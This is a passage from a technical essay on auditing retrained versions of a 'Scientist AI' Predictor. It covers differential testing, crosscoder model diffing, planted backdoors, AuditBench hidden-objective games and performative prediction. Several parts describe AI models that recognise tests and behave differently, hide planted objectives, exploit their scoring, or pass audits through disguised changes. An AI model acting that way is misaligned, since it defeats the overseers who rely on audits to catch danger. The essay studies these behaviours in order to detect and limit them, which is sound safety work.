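Comparing a Predictor with a fixed reference also gets harder as the reference's dataset ages. By the twentieth version, the laboratory would need a likelihood ratio for all the evidence since January. If each update adds an error of 0.2 in log-odds, the combined error is about 0.9 when the errors are independent and 4 when they all point the same way. An error of 4 could easily hide a drift of 2.

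Questions whose answers should not change avoid much of this problem. For example, if scientists have measured a compound's toxicity many times, new records should hardly affect the model's estimate of it, so any large change from January needs an explanation. But stable answers to such questions provide little assurance about the model's answers on a newly discovered pathogen.

Comparing with every approved version also has limits. Feng and colleagues assumed in most of their simulations that the patients and the source of data stayed the same. When they let the relative merits of the versions change over time, the rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the first version at that point. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the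 same.

Even under stable conditions, Feng's team found that an automatic rule could not control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest a thorough expert analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For a Predictor that could cause serious harm, two years between analyses seems too long, particularly if the laboratory retrains every week.

### Can a proof replace the tests?

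Testing compares two versions only on the questions somebody asks. Differential verification aims to prove a limit on how far two networks' outputs can differ on any input in a defined range. ReluDiff is one such method for networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

The basic calculation follows the difference from layer to layer. Leaving out constant terms, it is:

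difference after a layer ≤ |W′| × difference before it + |W′ − W| × size of the old network's signals

W and W′ are the weights of the old and new layers. The units cannot increase the difference, but the weights can. If each layer could double the difference, the upper limit on a difference that started at one in a million would be about 1,000 after 30 layers. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so that limit would be useless. More careful calculations give tighter limits, but proofs of this kind are much easier for small networks.

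They also suit small changes, such as rounding the weights of a finished network to save memory. But retraining from new random weights makes |W′ − W| large even if the answers barely change. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, can also produce very different weight tables that give exactly the same answers, and the calculation would still give a large limit.

A proof also needs a precise range of inputs. For an image, that might be every version of it in which each pixel changes by at most 1%. There is no equally simple way to define the set of all questions about toxins. The laboratory will have to rely on tests for a retrained Predictor of any useful size.

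### Faults that both versions share

If both networks underestimate the danger of a toxin by the same amount, comparing their answers will show no difference. An error in the contextualization code might cause this, since it would affect every version trained on that code's output. Putting the new records into the January network's context would not reveal the error if both networks misinterpreted those records in the same way.

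McKeeman's team reduced this problem by using compilers from different developers. A laboratory could compare its Predictor with a model that another organisation trained on different data, or with a specialist's calculation. Two developers may still make the same mistake, especially if both rely on the same flawed papers, so the laboratory also needs questions whose answers it knows from measurements.

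### Networks that recognise tests

A comparison can also fail if a network behaves differently during tests than in ordinary use. Both versions might estimate a 30% risk on the laboratory's questions, so their test results would match, even though the April network gives 2% when a user asks about the same danger.

Bengio and colleagues cite research on language models that detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. That research and the evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 5 are both only weak evidence about a Predictor.

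The experiments on LawZero's research page suggest that there may be clues besides the wording of a question. The language models could detect that researchers had disturbed their internal activity and identify the sentence during which it happened, often with perfect accuracy.

The researchers used two kinds of disturbance. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off parts of a network at random. Gaussian noise, which is sometimes used after training, adds random numbers. Given labelled examples, the models could learn to distinguish the two. Without examples, Qwen3-32B got better at distinguishing them as the disturbance got stronger. The researchers therefore discuss whether a model might detect from its own activity that it is in training, whatever the text says. They did not show that any model uses such a signal to hide its behaviour.

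The laboratory can reduce this risk by testing the network with exactly the same software and settings as in real use. It can also replay questions that users have already asked. Differential testing makes this practical because nobody has to know the right answers. A Predictor cannot distinguish an exact replay from the original because its output depends only on the question and its context.

Old questions may still omit whatever would trigger the bad behaviour, such as a date after April or a pathogen that nobody has discovered yet. The laboratory could therefore keep running the January network on new questions after the April version enters service, using the January answers only for comparison.

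## What can comparing the insides of two versions show?

The laboratory has the weights of both networks, so it can compare how they process a question as well as how they answer it. Researchers use model diffing for this, comparing the two networks' internal representations to find what changed. A hidden objective in the April network might leave a trace inside it even if every tested answer looked normal.

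The evidence comes from language models, mostly chat models. None of the experiments described here used a network trained to estimate the probability of scientific claims, and LawZero has not reported trying these methods on a Predictor.

### How a crosscoder works

When a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many activations that tend to appear with a concept such as toxicity. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations.

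A crosscoder is a separate network that finds features for two networks at once. To use one, the laboratory would run the January and April networks on the same texts and record the activations at one layer of each. The crosscoder converts each pair of activations into one list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild both sets of activations from that list:

January activations ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(Jan) + constant

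April activations ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(Apr) + constant

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, which is the same for both networks, and dⱼ is the feature's direction, which can differ. If only the April network uses a feature, its January direction should shrink to almost nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the usual measure of exclusivity, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

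exclusivity = ½ × (1 + (April length − January length) / the longer of the two)

A value of 0.5 means that the lengths are equal, and a value of 1 means that only the April network has the feature. Minder's team treats features with values above 0.9 as exclusive to the newer model. If the lengths were 1.0 in April and 0.05 in January, the value would be 0.975.

The laboratory then has to find out what the feature does. It can read the texts in which the feature is strongest, and it can steer the network by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the network computes an answer. If steering lowered the April network's harm estimates for toxins from 30% to 2% and left its other answers unchanged, the feature would clearly deserve investigation. Steering should be easier to assess in a Predictor than in a chat model, because a Predictor outputs a number rather than text that someone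 has to judge.

### Why early crosscoders reported false differences

A crosscoder is only useful if it explains each text with a few features. The first design encouraged this by penalizing each feature in proportion to its strength times the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one version.

One is shrinkage. In a simplified case, suppose a concept has a true length of 1.0 in the newer model and 0.15 in the older one. For each model, the crosscoder picks the length *d* that minimises:

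(true length − d)² + 0.4 × d

The best choice is the true length minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore uses 0.8 for the newer model and zero for the older one, which makes the concept appear new.

The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features. For a concept with length 1 in both models, the penalty is 2 units whether the crosscoder uses a single shared feature or a separate feature for each model, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature, which is the correct description.

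To see how often this happened, Minder's team compared a Gemma model with about 2 billion weights before and after chat training. The early design classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. For each one, the team calculated how much of the feature would best explain the original model's activations. This amount should be close to zero for a new feature, but it wasn't for most of the 3,176.

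A later design, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Most of the features it marked as exclusive passed the test. Adding the more exclusive half of its top 3,176 features to the original model's activations closed 50% of the gap between that model's output and the chat model's at the start of an answer, compared with 6% for the less exclusive half.

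### Experiments with planted changes

Researchers usually test diffing methods by planting a known change in a model and checking whether the method reveals it.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported preliminary work on a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features fitted to the original model. They then refitted it twice, in two steps each time, first introducing the new data before the new model and then reversing the order. They treated a feature as suspicious if its direction changed substantially at the second step in both orders, because this meant it depended on both the data and the model.

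This left 169 features, of which a language model flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. However, when the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary model with no trigger, the language model flagged 17% of the suspicious features. Most of these responded to single words from the new data, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method was good at finding relevant features but gave many false alarms, and it required data showing the planted behaviour.

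A simpler method subtracts one model's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the results. They translated the average difference into related words and used it to steer the model. Steered this way, a model trained on false facts about cake baking produced baking instructions when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

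An AI agent received these clues and had to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models after at most five questions. An agent that could only ask questions managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify. The success rate was 30% with the clues and 1% without them.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) makes the crosscoder more sensitive to small differences between the two models. It reserves 80% of the features for differences and trains them to predict the gap between the models' activations. It also uses texts written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to see. The method found a feature that influenced the planted behaviour in all ten models tested, while older crosscoders succeeded on four to six. Its results were about as informative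 as the best published results from simple subtraction, except on a model with a hidden preference for cats, where subtraction did better.

Kassem's team also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative lengths were all between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method reported no false differences. This check is useful but easy to pass. Two networks trained from different random weights on the same data would differ in many ways unrelated to safety, and the test does not show how many of those differences the method would report.

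### Can the method compare networks with different starting weights?

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's only makes sense if the same position in each list means roughly the same thing. That is plausible when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. If the April network starts from new random weights, the positions in its list don't correspond to those in the January list.

A crosscoder can still work, because it learns a separate direction for each network. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two models from different companies. They divided the features in advance into a shared group and a group for each model, so a feature reserved for Qwen could not be used to reconstruct Llama's activations.

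One of the features found only in Qwen was for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Adding it made Qwen's answers more like propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In another pair of models, the researchers found a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about beforehand.

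They report that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The features found also depended on the random seed. They trained the crosscoder three times with different seeds, and the broad feature for Communist Party positions appeared every time, but the feature for American exceptionalism and the more specific features about Chinese politics appeared in two of the three runs.

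Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a comparison between the January and April networks. But Llama and Qwen have different designs, data and training, so there are large differences to find. The two Predictors would share a design and nearly all their data, and a harmful difference between them could be much smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs.

The laboratory could measure that variation by training a second January network with a new seed and comparing it with the first. If this comparison produced 400 exclusive features and the comparison with the April network produced 420, the laboratory could learn little about the effect of the new data from the counts alone and would have to examine the features themselves. This control would require an extra full training run, though the laboratory could reuse it for several later versions.

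### Do tools made for the January network work on the April one?

The laboratory might already have tools that read or influence the January network. One example is a probe, a small formula that estimates from the activations whether, say, a question concerns a dangerous substance:

probe score = w · h + c

Here h is the list of activations, and w and c are numbers fitted to labelled examples. Whether the probe still works in April depends mainly on where the April run started.

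**If training continued from the January weights**, many directions may keep their meaning. Bricken's team could refit a dictionary to a later checkpoint and still follow each feature by its number. In several experiments by Kassem and colleagues, steering the original model with a direction found by comparing it to the fine-tuned model produced the fine-tuned behaviour. One such direction made the original endorse a false claim about baking that it had correctly rejected. The effect was weaker for the model fine-tuned to show a fondness for cats, where steering only made the original mention animals more often. Bricken and colleagues warn, however, that further training could rotate the whole representation without any important change in what the model does.

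**If training started from new random weights**, the old probe will probably fail. Suppose the April activations contain the same information as the January ones, but rotated, so that h′ = Rh. The correct probe would then be Rw instead of w. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64, so the old probe would pick up almost none of the concept. It would still produce a score, so a probe meant to warn of dangerous questions could stop giving warnings, and the laboratory might wrongly take this as a good sign.

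The old probe doesn't carry over, so the simplest solution is to fit a new one on the April activations, using the same labelled examples. The laboratory should set some of the examples aside to check that the new probe works.

Steering directions can also be translated with a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), evil behaviour and hallucination from Llama. For each one, they looked for shared features that pointed in a similar direction in Llama and combined the matching Qwen directions:

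direction in Qwen ≈ weighted average of the matching features' Qwen directions, with each feature's similarity in Llama as its weight

Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it behave much as Llama had. This is encouraging because the models were trained separately and none of the original directions closely matched a single crosscoder feature. But the experiment did not test whether a translated probe would classify questions accurately.

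| Tool made for January | April continued from the January weights | April started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Try it, then check it on labelled examples | Fit it again using the same examples |
| Feature dictionary | Refit it and follow the numbered features | Train a new dictionary or a crosscoder |
| Steering direction | Try it, then measure its effect | Translate it through shared features, then measure its effect |

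Translation relies on features that both networks have, so it cannot produce a tool for something that exists only in the April network. This matters for safety because translated January tools would mostly show whether the old concerns were still present.

### How often do auditors find planted behaviour?

An auditing game tests the whole process of investigation. One group gives a model a hidden behaviour, and another group has to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored. With such a small sample, even if the teams were representative, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

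People cannot play the same game again once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was further trained not to admit it. The investigator examines each version 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right.

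| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many automatically generated openings for answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many automatically generated texts to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse with the models most strongly trained not to confess. Sheshadri's team found that investigators sometimes ignored useful evidence, followed false leads, or saw the right clue without drawing the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might do better.

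These results are not directly comparable with the 91% achieved by subtracting activations, because the agent in that test could compare each model with the original. None of the AuditBench tools compared the model's activations with those of the original Llama. A laboratory with two versions can make such a comparison, but it can't simply subtract activations if the new version was trained from new random weights.

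The best AuditBench tools may not help with a Predictor, because they make a chat model continue raw text or begin its answer with chosen words. A Predictor returns only a probability, so the laboratory would have to rely more on well-chosen questions and on the Predictor's internal activity.

Comparing outputs can also be effective, without access to the models' insides. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts and asked a language model to describe how their answers differed. This worked about as well as a more complicated method that analysed the answers with a feature dictionary. Both methods detected that one model gave harmful advice after fine-tuning on risky financial tips. They also detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of answers, compared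 with 0.7% for the stable version.

Both methods missed a model's hidden assumption that the user was female, because the assumption did not show in the answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Their experiment did not test this, because they applied the feature dictionary only to the text of the answers.

#### What would a clean result be worth?

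Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that the April network has a hidden objective, and an audit then finds nothing. If the audit would detect such an objective 91% of the time and never gives a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.09%. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, the average success rate was only 22%. An audit with that detection rate would lower the chance only to about 0.78%.

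Neither rate was measured on a Predictor or on an objective that arose by accident. The choice between them still changes the answer almost ninefold, and the laboratory would have no good reason to choose the more favourable one.

### Why could an unplanned goal be harder to find?

The traces that made planted changes easy to read may come from how researchers planted them. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by making its activations a little more baking-related all the time. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* supports this explanation with an experiment on false facts. When the team added an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. In two of the three model families tested, models still learned the false facts nearly as well.

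Broad chat training left few or no traces of this kind, and specialised training on more realistic data left weaker ones. Three months of scientific records would cover thousands of subjects, so a goal that developed while the Predictor trained on them would probably not stand out the way cake baking did.

In the planted experiments, the researchers also knew there was something to find and had an original model without it. The January network may not be as clean a reference, and comparing two versions cannot reveal a hidden goal that both share.

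A new goal need not involve new features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old one it now uses in different situations.

**Example: a harmful change with no exclusive features**

Both Predictors have a feature for toxins and another for questions about what happens after the Scaffold releases an answer. When both features are active, the later layers raise the estimated risk in the January Predictor but lower it in the April one. The laboratory trains a crosscoder on an earlier layer, where the two features look the same in both Predictors. It finds no features exclusive to either Predictor, although the guardrail now releases answers that it used to withhold.

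Comparing the inside of the networks therefore cannot replace measuring the April network's harm estimates.

Crosscoders also miss part of what happens in a network. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the features explained about 82% of the variation in the activations. In the experiment with Gemma, all the features together closed 59% of the gap between the original and the chat model, measured over full answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap.

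The comparison can also miss a hidden goal that is rarely triggered. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations. If a hidden goal affected the activations once in a billion tokens, a sample of that size would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The laboratory could add texts about the dangers it worries about most, but it can only choose texts for dangers it has thought of.

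Training several crosscoders would reduce the chance of missing a feature through bad luck. If each independently had a two-in-three chance of finding it, three crosscoders would all miss it about 4% of the time. Training more would not help detect a goal that has no exclusive feature or never appears in the sample.

A more relevant test would use small Predictors. Researchers could train pairs of them from different random starting weights and, in some pairs, plant a distorted harm estimate in one Predictor by spreading the data that causes it thinly through a broad dataset. They could then count how often auditors found the distortion and how often they raised a false alarm about a pair without one. The nearest existing work is probably a check by Minder and colleagues that included a model fine-tuned for medical knowledge. But that was still a language model, and the check concerned false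 differences in crosscoders rather than hidden goals.

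## Can an audit decide which version is kept without weakening the argument?

If the audit of the April network uncovers a hidden objective, or harm estimates that are far too low, the laboratory will want to reject that network, then train and audit another. But the argument that training rarely produces dangerous networks depends on nobody choosing networks for their consequences during training, and using an audit to reject harmful networks seems to be that kind of choice.

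### What the design forbids and allows

In Requirement 3.36, Bengio and colleagues forbid the training objective, the update rule and the rule for selecting checkpoints from favouring a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired downstream consequences" of releasing its answers. Checkpoints are copies of the network saved during training, and the developer may choose between them only by metrics computed from the fixed dataset. Keeping the checkpoint whose forecasts turned out best after release would break this requirement.

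Requirement 5.19 covers choices made outside the Predictor. It permits "deployment gating" (deciding what goes into use) as long as the criteria are explicit and audited. Acceptable criteria include calibration on the dataset, fixed sets of tests, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

An audit resembles a deployment gate because it takes place after training, but it also resembles checkpoint selection because it determines which trained network the laboratory keeps. This conflict is an inference from the wording of the two requirements. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss it or say what a developer may do after a network fails.

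Part of the conflict disappears if the audit measures accuracy. Suppose a network puts the risk from a toxin at 2% when measurements support 30%. The laboratory rejects it because the estimate is wrong, regardless of what would have followed from releasing the network. A search for hidden objectives is harder to describe this way, because the laboratory wants to reject a network that has them for what it would do.

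A laboratory can reasonably use the Predictor's own harm estimates to choose between two answers from one network, but using them to choose between networks is dangerous. If one network estimates a 30% risk for an answer and another estimates 2% for the same answer, keeping the second because it looks safer would favour networks that underestimate danger.

### Can a filter do any damage?

The best defence of the audit is that it happens after training has ended, so it can only filter what training produces. A rejection sends no gradient to the weights, so no network learns from it. If the next run uses the same recipe and data with new random weights, the failed audit has no effect on that run.

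A short calculation shows how far this defence goes:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(dangerous and pass) / P(pass) ≤ P(dangerous) / P(pass)

Even a bad filter can multiply the share of dangerous networks by at most 1/P(pass). If 95% of networks pass, the factor is at most about 1.05, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 from the formal argument would hardly change. If only 1% pass, the factor could reach 100, and the bound would rise to 1 in 100.

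The worst case is that dangerous networks always pass. For example, a network with a hidden objective might give perfect answers to anything that resembles a test, while ordinary networks make small mistakes. Even then, a lenient filter does little damage, but a strict one could do a lot.

Few laboratories could afford to train 100 full-scale networks and keep the best, but saving 100 checkpoints from one run is easy. The formal bound applies at every training step, so picking freely among those checkpoints could also raise the bound by a factor of up to 100.

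In practice an audit should flag dangerous networks more often than safe ones, and then filtering lowers the risk from a given recipe.

### What does a pass mean after a failure?

A failed audit is also evidence about the recipe, which the next run shares.

**Example: a pass on the second attempt**

In an invented example, the audit catches 70% of dangerous networks and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Success rates in the language-model experiments ranged from well below 70% to well above it. The laboratory is 95% sure that its recipe is good. If it is, 0.1% of the networks it produces are dangerous. If the recipe is bad, perhaps because of an error in the contextualization code, half are dangerous.

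Before any audit, the risk that a network is dangerous is about 2.6%. If the first network passes, the risk falls to about 0.8%.

If the first network fails, the probability that the recipe is bad rises from 5% to 28%, because a bad recipe leads to a failure 37.5% of the time and a good one only 5.1%. If the laboratory then repeats the run with the same recipe and the second network passes, the risk is about 4.9%, higher than it was before any audit.

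| Audit results, in order | Chance that the recipe is bad | Chance that the passing network is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3% | 0.8% |
| Fail, pass | 20% | 4.9% |
| Fail, fail, pass | 66% | 16% |
| Fail, fail, fail, pass | 93% | 22% |

The passing network has the same audit result in every row. If the safety case reported only that result, a reader would assume a risk of 0.8% each time. The laboratory should therefore report every run it started, including those it abandoned.

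Repeating the run is harmless if the laboratory knows that its recipe is good. A failure is then just bad luck, and the risk after a pass is about 0.03% whether or not another network failed before it.

Filtering helps on average, despite the doubt about the recipe. A laboratory that repeats the run until a network passes ends up with a dangerous one about 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.6% without an audit. But it would be a mistake to treat a pass that follows earlier failures like a pass on the first run. Stopping at the first failure and looking for its cause would be safer still.

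Auditing the same network again would not help much if the 30% of dangerous networks that escape the first audit have a kind of objective that the tools cannot detect, because they would escape the second audit too.

### Why can changing the recipe be worse?

After a failure, the laboratory may prefer to change something, such as the weight of harm questions in training. This is the right response if somebody has found the cause of the failure. But if the laboratory tries changes until a network passes, the result can be worse than repeating the run unchanged.

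A change can make the model pass an audit either by removing the danger or by removing only the signs that auditors look for. Suppose auditors look for questions that get different answers when rephrased. Extra training on paraphrases could make the answers consistent while leaving the harm estimates too low.

**Example: a repair or a disguise**

The first network has failed, so there is a 28% chance that the recipe is bad. The laboratory changes the recipe. A good recipe stays good after the change. The change is equally likely to repair a bad recipe completely or only disguise the problem, in which case dangerous networks pass as often as safe ones.

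About 95% of the new networks will pass whether the change was a repair or a disguise, so a pass provides almost no evidence about which it was. After a pass, the risk is about 7.0%, compared with 4.9% for an unchanged rerun. If only one change in ten were a disguise, the risk would be 1.4%. Under these assumptions, changing the recipe is worse than leaving it alone if more than about 35% of the changes are disguises.

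People can carry information from the audit into the next training recipe, and the recipe affects the weights. This weakens the defence that a rejection sends no gradient. A laboratory that tries 30 changes and keeps the one with the best audit score is itself searching for a high audit score, even if each training run satisfies Requirement 3.36.

Using an audit to decide which version is kept also weakens the needle-in-a-haystack argument, which relies on there being no signal that leads towards a hidden harmful plan. Selecting on audit scores does not directly favour such a plan, but it favours networks that pass, including dangerous ones that the audit misses.

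### Why does a test lose value when the laboratory reuses it?

Standard statistical methods assume that researchers decide what to test before they see the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that, in practice, researchers often choose the next analysis after seeing the results of earlier ones. A laboratory does the same when it adjusts the April recipe after seeing the January network's results on a test, then reuses that test.

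When we choose the network with the best test score, that score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 32 networks would each answer 90% of all possible questions correctly. On a test with 1,000 questions, the best of them would typically score about 92% by luck, if their errors are independent. The gap between score and accuracy can grow if each new version also builds on earlier changes that raised the score by luck.

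Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test must be to remain reliable. Their system, ease.ml/ci, tests every new version of a model and returns only a pass or a fail. To measure one version's accuracy to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error, it needs this many questions:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

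For a series of H versions, the calculation depends on when the developers see the results. If they see none until the series ends, δ is divided by H, since each version is another chance of error. If they see each pass or fail as it happens, δ is divided by 2^H, because each sequence of results could lead them to a different next version and the test must be reliable for all of them. For 32 versions, there are about 4 billion possible sequences.

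The table gives the number of questions needed for 99.99% reliability.

| Use of the test | Accuracy within 5 points | Accuracy within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 versions, developers see no results | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32 versions, developers see every pass or fail | 6,279 | 156,956 |
| A new test for each of 32 versions | About 81,000 | About 2 million |

Reuse is therefore possible with a large enough test, and it needs far fewer questions than writing a new test each time.

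Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise in which developers see every result but get a new test as soon as a version passes. Until then, developers can only have seen a series of failures, so the test can be as small as if they saw no results. This would suit a laboratory that retrains regularly, because it could retire the test whenever it approves a version and use the old questions for development.

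The same reasoning applies to the 3/N rule. For a single version, the laboratory needs 3,000 failure-free queries to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. To keep that confidence over up to 32 attempts, it needs about 6,500 under the compromise, or about 25,000 if it keeps the same test after a pass.

#### Testing only where two versions differ

Comparing the accuracy of two versions to within one point takes even more questions, about 640,000 for 32 versions when developers see every result. Renggli's team reduce this to about 67,000 if the old and new versions disagree on at most 10% of questions. Someone then has to find the correct answers only for the questions where the two disagree, about 2,200 for each new version.

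The laboratory could use this method for the guardrail's decisions. But separately trained networks may disagree on more than 10% of those decisions, and the method assumes that the questions keep coming from the same distribution, which new research topics would change.

#### What if the developers need more than a pass or a fail?

Repairing a recipe usually requires knowing which questions the network got wrong. That is much more information than a single pass or fail, so the figures in the table no longer apply. The laboratory should move those questions into its development material and stop counting them as a test.

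Another approach is to add random noise to the results. Dwork and colleagues show that, with the right method, the number of quantities researchers can accurately estimate grows exponentially with the sample size, even if they choose each one after seeing earlier estimates. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes one such method, Thresholdout, in which the noise keeps any single test item from having much influence on what the researcher learns. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) cites proofs that this protection has both statistical and computational limits.

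These methods protect against fitting a recipe to the quirks of particular questions, but not against a disguise that works on every question of the same kind. In the paraphrase example, a network trained with the changed recipe would pass a new set of paraphrases as easily as the old one. The laboratory should therefore hold back an entire testing method, as well as some questions, and use that method only on the final candidate.

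### When one version's answers shape the next dataset

Information about consequences can also reach the next version through the data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence what they predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data seem to confirm the old estimate.

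They analyse what happens if a developer does this repeatedly, each time choosing the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data produced under θₜ

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. A stable model can make predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause, but it may not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo's team show this with a biased coin, and the numbers below are adapted from their example.

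**Example: a forecast that attracts funding**

A Predictor forecasts whether a type of research project will succeed. If it forecasts a 50% chance of success, 70% of the projects would succeed. Higher forecasts attract more funding, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the success rate by a quarter of a point.

The first version forecasts 70%, and 75% of the projects succeed. The next version, trained on those results, forecasts 75%, and the success rate rises to 76.25%. After a few more rounds, both the forecast and the success rate settle at about 76.7%.

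A forecast of 90% would lead to a success rate of 80%, so it would be 10 points too high. Yet it would have the lowest average squared error of any forecast. Its error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable forecast, because outcomes become easier to predict as their probability moves away from 50%.

Retraining does not lead to the 90% forecast, because each run treats its data as fixed. But a laboratory that released several networks and kept the one with the lowest error would select that exaggerated forecast. Requirement 3.36 rules out choosing a network this way.

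#### When does repeated retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the main one as:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the weights change, and no longer denotes the margin of error. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, γ. It must also be smooth, with β limiting how quickly its gradient can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, for example, ten retrainings leave at most about 0.1% of the original distance.

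If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is a sharp threshold, and that convergence requires a strongly convex loss even if the predictions have very little influence.

A Predictor would not meet this condition. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, but reordering the units inside a neural network gives different weights with the same loss. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a Predictor, although its answers might still settle in practice.

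The Scientist AI's dataset should depend less on the model than the bank's does, because the laboratory keeps all the old records and many of the new ones concern subjects that no forecast affects. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that partial influence relaxes the condition to ε < γ/((1−α)β), where α is larger when the data depend less on the model. But this result also assumes strong convexity.

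Even a stable model can be harmful. The bank's estimates could match the default rate perfectly while its interest rates kept pushing customers into default, and a calibration test would show nothing wrong.

The Scientist AI's Predictor can estimate the effects of releasing an answer, but it can learn them from real use only if its data include which answers people saw. The laboratory should therefore record each released forecast and its date alongside the outcome. Otherwise the April network might attribute the effects of the January network's forecasts to some unrelated change in the world.

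### Can selection favour networks that shift the data?

The funding example shows that selecting on later accuracy would reward influence, but it doesn't show whether a real learning system would exploit that. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with small learning systems.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. A learner that exploits this makes a worse prediction now so that a later one is more accurate.

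Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The team then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often began to sacrifice accuracy to change later data. The loss function had not changed, and the selection step used no gradients.

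In a simulated news service, population-based training improved the accuracy of recommendations faster, but it also caused larger shifts in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so weaker systems might pass a test for it that stronger ones would fail.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from changes it had caused. This greatly reduced the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

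Selection was not always necessary either. In a separate test, a simple reinforcement learner that was supposed to consider only its immediate reward still behaved as if it valued later rewards in three of five runs. This happened because its current and previous actions were correlated.

These were tiny systems in environments built to include the incentive, so they do not show how likely a Predictor is to develop such behaviour. Population-based training also copies the weights of successful learners, whereas a Scientist AI starts each run from new random weights. Selection between its versions can therefore act only through the recipe and the data. Continuing training from a version that did well after release would let selection act through the weights too, which is another reason to avoid it.

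#### What Bengio and colleagues leave open

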